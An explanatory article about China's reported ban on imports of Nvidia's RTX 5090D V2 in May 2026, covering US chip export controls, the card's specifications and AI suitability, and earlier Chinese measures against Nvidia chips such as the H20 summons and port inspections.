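# China's reported ban on an Nvidia gaming chip during Trump's Beijing visit in May 2026

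## How did Nvidia's sales to China come to depend on two governments?

On 19 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had put an Nvidia graphics card, the RTX 5090D V2, on a customs list of banned goods. Trivium China, in *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), dated the listing to 15 May, when Donald Trump was in Beijing on a state visit with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had joined the trip late, boarding Air Force One in Alaska, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Nvidia had made the card only for China and had reduced its performance to comply with American export rules, but China was now reportedly blocking its import.

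### Chips, licences and customs

Nvidia started in California in 1993, making graphics technology for personal computers. Its main product is still the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. A screen shows millions of dots, and a GPU works out the colours of thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few at a time. AI needs the same kind of arithmetic. A neural network, the type of program behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training it means repeatedly running examples through those numbers and adjusting them slightly. Nearly all of that work consists of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. Running the finished model for its users takes similar arithmetic, and Nvidia told shareholders in its *Annual Review* (2026) that this had overtaken training as the dominant workload.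 Data centres accounted for $194 billion of the company's $216 billion in revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026.

Large models need many GPUs working together, so buyers consider more than a chip's raw speed. They also consider its memory bandwidth (how much data it can move to and from its memory each second) and its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it can pass data to other chips). US officials have set limits on each of these three properties at different times.

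An export control is a government's limit on what companies may sell abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these limits for advanced chips. The bureau usually requires exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright. The outcome then depends heavily on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse applications by default, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one on its facts.

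An import restriction limits what may come into a country. In China, the General Administration of Customs decides at the border whether goods may enter. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the reported step against the RTX 5090D V2 as an import-related measure. Neither government's permission can replace the other's. A licence from Washington does not give a Chinese buyer the right to bring a chip through Chinese customs, and Washington can refuse a licence even when a Chinese buyer wants the chip.

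### From the A100 to the H20

According to Nvidia's annual filing, the US government imposed licensing requirements in August 2022 on exports to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips, and of complete systems containing them. It published general rules on 7 October. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, speed up military decisions and planning, and commit human rights abuses. The rules also restricted chip-making equipment, since a ban on buying such chips would achieve little if China could make them itself.

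Export controls have to define restricted chips by numerical limits, so engineers can design chips that stay within those limits. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia therefore slowed the link between chips, kept most of the computing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

In October 2023 the bureau closed that route. Its new rules, summarised in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which is processing performance relative to chip size. Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800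 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. Exporters of certain chips just below the performance limit had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a licence. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

The 2023 requirements were the first to cover gaming hardware. The bureau exempted chips for consumer applications but required notification for "a small number of high-end gaming chips" so that it could see where they went. Nvidia lists the RTX 4090, its top gaming card at the time, among the affected products.

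The bureau spoke of "loopholes" and "workarounds" in the controls. Nvidia rejects the charge that it follows the letter of the rules but not their spirit, and it has a point, because a company that sells a chip below a published limit is doing what the limit permits. But the government had written the limits to hold back China's AI, so a chip that met them and was still very useful for AI was bound to make officials review the limits again.

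Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* explains that Nvidia designed its next such chip, the H20, to meet the US limits for China. It had far less computing power than the H100 but kept fast memory and interconnects. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, too, needed a licence. Nvidia had spent three years designing chips to fit the government's thresholds, but this time officials used the H20 itself as the threshold. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them.

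Nvidia (2025) reported that the change led to a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips earlier in the quarter, about a tenth of its revenue for the period, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

About three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume, and in August 2025 it granted licences for some Chinese customers. US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring this. By the end of January 2026 Nvidia had earned roughly $60 million from H20 sales under those licences, little more than 1% of what the chip had earned in part of a single quarter before the restriction. The Chinese government had also become an obstacle by publicly questioning the chip's security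 and discouraging customers from buying it.

Up to this point, Washington would set a limit, Nvidia would respond with a weaker chip for China, and Washington would set another limit when that chip proved good enough to worry officials. Each round left Nvidia with inventory that might suddenly become unsaleable and gave Chinese customers another reason to doubt that a product would still be available the following year.

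### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump broke the sequence by announcing that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the United States (*Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, 2025). In the same post, he complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20, but Nvidia sells it around the world and never cut it down for China. It has more high-bandwidth memory than the H100, which Washington had thought too powerful for China in 2022.

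In the meantime, Nvidia had moved on from the H200 to Blackwell, with another generation, Rubin, on the way, and Trump's approval covered neither, as Boak reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), arguing that controls should evolve with technology. On this view, the limit depends on how far China stays behind the best American chips, so an older chip becomes safer to sell as newer ones appear.

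The detailed terms took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips below two ceilings. One is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. The H200 falls under both, as does the MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD. An applicant also has to meet a list of conditions, among them:

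- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Exports will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter will supply a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
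- An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal will test samples in the United States before the chips leave for China.

Existing bans on military users and uses continue to apply, and meeting every condition secures a review but does not guarantee a licence. Because the volume cap limits sales to China to half of American sales, Nvidia cannot use the new route for the China-specific designs that Trump had complained about, which are not sold in the United States. The RTX 5090D V2, which went on sale in China in August 2025, is a product of the older approach. Asia Times described it as a card that Nvidia engineered to comply with the US export rules.

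Trump's post did not say how the 25% would reach the Treasury. Nvidia's suppliers make its chips outside the United States, so an H200 bound for China must first enter the country for laboratory testing, and the government can then charge an import tariff. On 14 January Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), that put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) names the H200 as an example. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and various other domestic uses are exempt, so the duty falls on chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) points out. Importers who re-export goods can often claim the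 duty back, but the proclamation rules that out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

In February 2026 the US government granted Nvidia a licence to send small numbers of H200 chips to specific Chinese customers. When Nvidia filed its annual report soon afterwards, it had earned nothing under the licence, and it told investors it did not know whether China would allow any of the chips in.

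### The American argument over selling

Supporters of sales base their case on software as much as hardware. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving that code to another maker's chips takes time and money. In their view, selling Nvidia chips to Chinese data centres helps keep Chinese developers on American tools, because developers who can't get the chips have a reason to learn a Chinese alternative, and its maker gains customers. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler, giving the official version, said more mildly that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

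Nvidia also told investors that its effective exclusion from China's data centres had already helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. Nvidia has an interest in making this claim, and the risk sections of annual filings tend to be pessimistic, but the mechanism is plausible.

Opponents of the sales object to what the chips could be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2023 that advanced AI could improve military planning, electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and could support surveillance by facial recognition. Such systems depend heavily on computing power, so selling it to a rival helps the rival's laboratories and, quite possibly, its armed forces. A tariff does not prevent this. The January conditions try to, but they rely on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, and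 Washington has limited means of checking what happens inside a Chinese data centre. TechCentral.ie reported that Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy. Some Republicans were uneasy too. In October 2025 the Republican-led Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill. According to Nvidia, the act would have restricted the administration's freedom to loosen the Biden-era rules.

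Much of the disagreement is about how soon China could make comparable chips in sufficient numbers. If it could do so within a few years, withholding Nvidia's products would mostly reduce Nvidia's sales and speed up China's progress. Otherwise, each H200 sold adds computing power that Chinese developers would not have had. American policy has also weakened the dependence argument. Customers depend on a supplier only if they expect it to keep supplying them, and Washington's treatment of the H20 in 2025 gave Chinese customers reason to expect that Nvidia would not. Nvidia warned investors that licensing requirements encourage customers in China to look for alternatives.

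The argument was still going on in late November 2026, when PBS News covered it in *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026). By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping its US-approved AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The sale also depended on Beijing, though both camps in Washington tended to treat it as America's to allow or refuse. Reuters reported on 8 December 2025, in an article reproduced in LexisNexis' *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025), that it was unclear whether Trump's permission would lead to any new sales, because Beijing had told companies not to use American technology. Nvidia told investors in its annual filing that, under the current rules and politics, it could not deliver a competitive data-centre product for China that both governments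 would approve.

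## What is the RTX 5090D V2, and why would a gaming card matter for AI?

The RTX 5090D V2 is a graphics card for desktop PCs, whereas Washington and Beijing had mostly been arguing over chips for data centres. Nvidia could sell the card in China without an export licence, even though it belongs to the Blackwell generation.

The RTX 5090D V2 is a reduced version of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card worldwide. Nvidia developed it in two steps, each in response to a different American limit.

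| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cores | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bus | 512 bits | 512 bits | 384 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |
| Rated AI performance | 3,352 TOPS | 2,375 TOPS | 2,375 TOPS |
| Launch | 30 January 2025 | January 2025 | 12 August 2025 |
| List price | $1,999 (no official mainland price) | 16,499 yuan | 16,499 yuan |

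The memory bus is the set of data lines between the processor and its memory. TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second, measured here on low-precision numbers that AI programs can use.

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page confirms the full card's cores, memory, bus and AI rating, and Nvidia's technical paper on the Blackwell design gives its bandwidth. The Chinese versions are harder to check at the source, but the board makers' specifications agree with the table. ASUS's *TUF-RTX5090 D-32G-GAMING* covers the first 5090D, and MSI's *GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 24G VENTUS 3X OC* (2025) covers the V2's memory. The 2,375 figure for the V2 comes from Nvidia's Chinese website, according to Khan's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 D V2 Launched Officially At 16,499 Yuan*.

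### The first 5090D

All three cards use the same processor, the GB202, which has 92 billion transistors. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* points out that the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, also uses it. The "gaming" label therefore reflects a card's price and memory more than its processor.

Nvidia had made a Chinese version of its previous top card, the RTX 4090, by removing about a tenth of the cores. For the 5090D, it kept every core and lowered only the AI rating, by 29%. The Taiwanese hardware site KOC reported in *NVIDIA 推出中國版 RTX 5090D,遊戲效能跟標準版一樣* that Nvidia told customers the 5090D would run games exactly as well as the 5090.

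The American rules explain the odd figure of 2,375. Their main threshold for total processing performance (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits) is 4,800. Nvidia's AI rating counts operations on four-bit numbers and doubles the total on the assumption that the chip can skip half of them. Without the doubling, the 5090D performs about 1,187 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by four bits gives 4,750, just under the threshold. The same calculation for the full 5090 gives 6,704.

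The first 5090D went on sale in China in early 2025, although some later accounts say it never shipped. Nvidia cut off supply that spring. Morales reported in *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China* that, according to a Chinese trade post, Nvidia had cancelled all undelivered orders and would take no new ones for the second quarter. Nvidia had made no public statement at that point. KOC added in *連降規版都不給你用!NVIDIA 全面停止中國 RTX 5090D 顯卡出貨* that the card had been in shops for some time and that the remaining stock would soon run out. But board makers were still selling leftover stock shortly before the V2 arrived that summer, as Khan reported in *RTX 5090 D V2 Will Reportedly Cost $830 Less*.

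That article also repeated a forum rumour that the V2 would cost 14,000 yuan, against 20,000 for its predecessor. Nvidia instead gave it the predecessor's actual list price, 16,499 yuan, although it has a quarter less memory. Nvidia launched the card on 12 August, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 GPU Launches Exclusively In China*. Two days later, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price* (Pabia, 2025) reported that major retailers were selling it, often above list price.

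Hong Kong prices give some idea of what the missing parts were worth. The cheapest full 5090 cost about $2,870 and the cheapest V2 about $2,100, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China for 16,499 yuan*. The two cards run most games about equally well. Scarcity must explain some of the price gap, but quite possibly a good part came from buyers who wanted the full 5090 for something other than games.

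### The bandwidth sum

Each line of the memory bus carries 28 gigabits per second on all three cards. Eight bits make a byte, so dividing the width of the bus by eight and multiplying by 28 gives the bandwidth in gigabytes per second:

- **RTX 5090 and 5090D:** 512 ÷ 8 × 28 = 1,792 GB/s
- **RTX 5090D V2:** 384 ÷ 8 × 28 = 1,344 GB/s

KOC reported in May 2025 that the US government had barred exports to China of GPUs with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more. The other reported limits were 1,100 GB/s for connections to other chips and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. The 5090D was well over the memory bandwidth limit, and the V2 is 4% under it.

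The 1,400 figure is often repeated, with only patchy official confirmation. Nvidia's April 2025 stock-market filing gives no number and uses the H20 as the benchmark. The H20's memory runs at about 4,000 GB/s, more than twice the speed of the 5090D's, so the filing alone would not explain why Nvidia withdrew the gaming card.

All three numbers appear in the definition of an advanced chip in the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). This is a bill, not a Commerce Department rule, and its licence requirement excludes chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres. The numbers probably come from the department's existing requirement, since all three are unlikely to match by chance.

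The V2's design also supports this. Each memory chip on these cards uses 32 lines of the bus and holds 2 GB. The full card has sixteen chips. Nvidia disabled four of the memory channels, leaving twelve chips and four empty spaces on the circuit board, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. Thirteen chips running at the same speed would have had a bandwidth of 1,456 GB/s, so twelve was the most Nvidia could fit without exceeding 1,400 GB/s.

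The reported limit did not strictly require less memory, though. Sixteen chips running at 21 gigabits per second per line would also have given 1,344 GB/s, with all 32 GB. Nvidia instead cut both capacity and speed, and the lost capacity may matter more for AI.

### What fits in 24 GB

The adjustable numbers in a language model are called parameters, and the card has to hold them in its own memory to run the model at full speed. Developers usually publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can round the numbers to eight or four bits, which makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. Blackwell cards have circuits for four-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia claims that careful rounding loses almost no quality. It gives the example of FLUX.dev, an image generator that needs over 23 GB of memory at 16 bits and under 10 GB at four.

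For example, Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32.8 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs about 66 GB of memory, far more than any of the three cards has. At eight bits it needs about 33 GB, slightly more than the full 5090 has. At four bits it needs a little over 16 GB, so the V2 can run it.

The model uses the remaining memory to store data about the conversation so far, which takes up roughly a quarter of a megabyte per token (a word or part of a word). The V2 has at most 7.6 GB left for this, enough for some 29,000 tokens. A 32 GB card has 8 GB more, which makes room for about twice as many tokens and so allows longer documents or more users at once.

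Memory bandwidth limits how fast the card can generate text, because the processor has to read practically all the model's parameters from memory to produce each new token. For a model whose parameters take up 16.4 GB, the V2's bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s allows at most 82 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 109 on the full card. Real speeds are lower, but even half the V2's maximum is faster than most people read.

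So the V2 can comfortably run open models of up to about 8 billion parameters as published, and models of around 30 billion after rounding. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 GB even at four bits per parameter, so it does not fit. Training takes much more memory. The usual method stores around 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its pending corrections and their running averages, so one V2 could fully train a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Adjusting a small part of a larger model takes far less memory than training all of it.

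### Many cards together

The obvious remedy is to use more cards. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it would fill the memory of fourteen V2s, leaving no room for the working notes.

Those fourteen cards would then have to exchange data constantly. A model works in layers, each using the results of the one before. If the cards split the work within every layer, they must combine their partial results dozens of times for every token before any of them can continue. Developers can reduce this traffic by giving each card a few whole layers instead, but then cards sit idle unless enough requests are in progress to keep them all busy.

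Data-centre chips get around this with NVLink, which *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes as Nvidia's fast, low-delay connection between GPUs. The gaming cards don't have NVLink and communicate through the PC's ordinary expansion slot, at about 128 GB/s counting both directions. The data-centre version of Blackwell has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, according to a conference presentation by Nvidia (2025), and up to 72 chips can work as one system. Each chip also has 288 GB of memory, twelve times as much as a V2, with up to 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Two of them could hold DeepSeek-R1 with room to spare.

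None of this matters much when each card can work independently. If a model fits on one V2, a company can put a copy on each of a hundred cards and send each customer's request to whichever card is free. The cards exchange almost no data, so a hundred do close to a hundred times the work of one. This arrangement suits chatbots based on smaller models, translation and image generation.

### The dispute over its use for AI

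The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, an account of the Financial Times story, describes the V2 as a workaround for Chinese AI buyers who could not get Nvidia's data-centre chips. It reports that they had been installing the card in racks to train and run models. The V2 gave them Blackwell computing power without an American licence.

Jon Peddie, a veteran analyst of the graphics industry, disagrees. He argues in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the smaller memory and narrower bus make the card unsuitable for serious AI work of either kind. Nvidia has also locked the card's AI speed in firmware, its built-in software. On this view, Nvidia never intended the card for developers of large models.

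Peddie is right about training large models, where the lack of NVLink matters most, but his dismissal goes too far for running models, as the Qwen example suggests. The V2 has as much memory as the RTX 4090 and a third more bandwidth, and the US government considered the 4090 powerful enough to put under export controls in 2023. AI developers may also buy a card that suits their work poorly, whatever Nvidia intended it for, if better ones are unavailable.

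There is better evidence of AI use for the V2's relatives than for the V2 itself. Morales reported that Chinese manufacturers were building AI training systems with the first 5090D, and mentioned a leaked model with a blower-style cooler. Such coolers push hot air out of the back of the case, so builders can pack cards tightly together, which few gamers need to do. Khan reported that sellers were supplying full 5090s on custom circuit boards to Chinese enterprises, despite the American ban, and that these were far more popular than the Chinese version. The first 5090D and the full 5090 both have 32 GB of memory. When the V2 appeared, Tom's Hardware said that AI was the main use for such cards in China and that this made the memory cut especially bad news.

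China could get Nvidia computing power by buying permitted cards or renting it abroad, but both the cards and the rentals were running short by November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The shortage suggests real demand for export-compliant hardware, but it doesn't show how much of that demand was for the V2.

Nobody has published a count of V2s in Chinese server racks. The Next Web put the card at a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which looks too high. Nvidia was forecasting $91 billion for the quarter, and 1% of that would require sales of nearly 400,000 cards even if the company received the full list price. Board makers and shops take a share, so the number needed would be higher still.

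There are also claims that some V2s were on sale with 48 GB of memory after workshops refitted them. Such a card could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at four bits, which would weaken Peddie's case considerably, although more memory on the same bus would not make the card faster. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documented Chinese repair shops modifying banned Nvidia cards by hand. But it was first released as a video on 17 August 2025, five days after the V2 went on sale, so it is evidence of the workshops' skill and not of what they later did with this card.

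## What had China already done to keep Nvidia chips out?

Nvidia could sell the RTX 5090D V2 without an American licence, but the card still had to pass through Chinese customs. By May 2026 Chinese authorities had spent ten months discouraging or blocking other Nvidia chips. Regulators announced two of the seven steps in the table, and reporters learned of the other five from anonymous sources.

| Step | Date | Who acted | What they did | How it became known |
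|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | Official announcement |
| 2 | July–August 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies | Pressed firms to avoid or stop buying the H20 | Unnamed sources |
| 3 | 15 September 2025 | State Administration for Market Regulation | Found, provisionally, that Nvidia had broken competition law | Official announcement |
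| 4 | Mid-September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Told large firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed sources |
| 5 | September–October 2025 | Chinese customs | Began strict checks on chip shipments at major ports | Unnamed sources |
| 6 | October–November 2025 | Regulators whom the sources did not identify | Barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres | Unnamed sources |
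| 7 | January 2026 | Chinese customs and other officials | Refused entry to the H200 and told firms not to buy it unless necessary | Unnamed sources |

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were already urging firms to choose domestic chips over the H20. Beijing also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 does not meet, according to *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg article carried by Gulf Times. Chinese customers kept buying the chip in large numbers until Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. The first two steps in the table came soon after July 2025, when Washington said sales could resume.

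### The H20

On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain "backdoors", hidden features through which a manufacturer could control a device or collect its data. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain such risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents (step 1). The regulator published the summons on its website, and the state news agency Xinhua reported it in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

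The regulator's two grounds were that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that two members of the House had introduced such a proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to help detect smuggling, but that the bill had not moved since. A bill that would require tracking in future chips is not evidence that the H20 already had it, and the regulator's statement included no technical findings. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or let anyone control them remotely.

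Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the statement, explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. Officials may summon a company when they find a significant risk, and the company must then address it. If it refuses, the fines most likely to apply are capped at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which Chinese officials had not mentioned. A review office can start one, with the approval of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, when any of 13 ministries and agencies believes a product may affect national security. The office opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government bodies and state-owned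 companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products. Many private companies, which the decision did not bind, also became wary of them.

After a summons, the regulator can accept the company's explanation or drop the matter without having to reverse a decision, whereas reversing a failed review would take another public decision. The public accusation may still deter customers.

Officials were already privately pressing those customers (step 2) through what is known in China as "window guidance", in which officials tell companies what they want in a meeting, a call or a letter, without publishing a rule. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cyberspace Administration had started doing this within a week of 15 July, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made remarks about the H20 that senior Chinese officials found insulting. That would put the first instructions before the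 summons. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* summarises the newspaper's account, in which the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to halt new orders. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then asked firms to stop buying any Nvidia chips, and the industry ministry reinforced the message in its own conversations.

Bloomberg and Reuters reported weaker measures. Bloomberg's sources said letters to a range of companies discouraged use of the H20, most strongly in government and national security work, but did not ban it. Reuters, in an article republished by Deccan Chronicle as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, reported that officials had called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller firms to ask why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones. Officials also worried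 that the paperwork Nvidia collected from customers for US government review might reveal client data. Reuters' sources said nobody had ordered the companies to stop buying, but The Information, a technology news site, reported the same day that the regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop.

These accounts may all be accurate, since three agencies were talking to many companies over several weeks and may have worded their guidance differently each time. The confusion also helps the government. Without a published text, officials can deny that a ban exists and say they only asked questions, while companies that must keep dealing with their regulators will probably comply. Officials can also quietly withdraw the guidance or let some companies buy and not others.

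China's effort to keep Nvidia chips out seems to have worked quickly. Several companies paused or reduced their orders. By 22 August Nvidia had told suppliers including Samsung and Amkor to stop work on the H20, according to The Information, as cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Asks Suppliers to Halt H20 Work, Information Says* (2025). Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July, Fortune (2025) reported, although a few Chinese customers had American licences by then. H20 sales were about $50 million in the following quarter.

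Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) attributes the missing orders to "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China, so Beijing may not have caused all of the loss. But competition alone is a poor explanation for such a sudden fall. Bloomberg reported in August that analysts broadly agreed Chinese companies still wanted the H20. Biden administration officials had estimated that running advanced AI models would cost those companies three to six times as much without it.

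### The competition case

On 15 September 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, announced a provisional finding that Nvidia had violated China's anti-monopoly law (step 3). The case concerned Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment for data centres. Chinese regulators approved the deal in 2020 on conditions, because they feared that the merged company could restrict competition in GPUs and networking, as Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) explains. In December 2024 they began investigating whether Nvidia had broken those conditions, and the provisional finding was that it had.

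China announced in a single sentence that Nvidia had violated antimonopoly laws, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. The announcement mentioned no punishment, only "further investigation" (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*).

The finding put pressure on Nvidia but did not stop anyone from importing or buying its chips. According to Caixin Global (2025), the law allows fines of up to 10% of the previous year's revenue. Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, about 13% of its total. The maximum fine would be roughly $13 billion if the regulator counted worldwide sales, or $1.7 billion if it counted only Chinese sales.

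A competition case is public from the start, so the regulator cannot deny it as officials can deny window guidance. But after a preliminary finding, the regulator can still choose to fine Nvidia, accept new commitments from it or leave the case open for years. While the case is open, Nvidia has a reason to avoid offending Beijing.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

Two days later, on 17 September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders (step 4). This is the nearest precedent for the reported ban on the gaming card. Nvidia had introduced the RTX Pro 6000D, a China-specific Blackwell chip, only about two months earlier. It is made for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and designers use, but companies can also use it for AI. The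 full-strength original, the RTX PRO 6000, has the same processor as the RTX 5090.

This step is better documented than most of the others. The Financial Times had three sources, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gives the same account from its own sources. Both reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, and that some had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. Buyers do this testing before they commit to a large order, so an instruction to stop it blocked future purchases as well as existing ones.

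The order's cost to Nvidia is less certain. Reuters had reported that month that demand for the chip was lukewarm and that some major companies had decided not to buy it. If so, some of the purchases the regulator banned would not have happened anyway.

The scope of the order is also uncertain. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word, and Bloomberg corrected its summary in *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In October the Financial Times described the September order as covering "all Nvidia products". Read literally, that would include gaming cards, but the order went to big technology companies, not to shops or people building their own PCs.

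The order was unpublished, so a company that had not been at the regulator's meetings could not look up whether it applied. Global Trade Alert lists the measure as firm-specific, with the instrument "unclear" and no date of revocation. The missing date means little, since the regulator could end an unpublished order without announcing it. Huang, in London that day, treated the reports as credible enough to comment on, and PC Gamer's *'I'm disappointed with what I see' says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes his response in its headline.

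### Ports and data centres

Some buyers will ignore guidance or buy through somebody else. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had sent teams of officers to major ports over the previous few weeks to inspect semiconductor shipments (step 5). Until then, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, customs had done little to stop chips entering as long as the importer paid the duties.

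Three people told the newspaper that customs was working with the Cyberspace Administration, and that the checks began with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D to make sure that companies obeyed the guidance. One of them said that customs had since extended the checks to all advanced semiconductor products, partly to catch smuggled chips. The newspaper had earlier reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips were smuggled into China in three months. Checking for smuggled chips also helped enforce American export controls, whether or not that was the aim. Some officers were also looking for false declarations in companies' past imports.

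The wider checks could in principle have caught the RTX 5090D V2, which had been on sale for two months, but the FT report did not mention gaming cards. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, customs did not comment, and Nvidia declined to, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports*.

Border checks are easy to defend in public because inspecting cargo is a customs officer's job. Officers can hold a shipment over its paperwork even if the chip isn't on a banned list, and the importer may never learn whether the paperwork or the chip caused the delay. If the government changes its mind, officers can resume clearing shipments.

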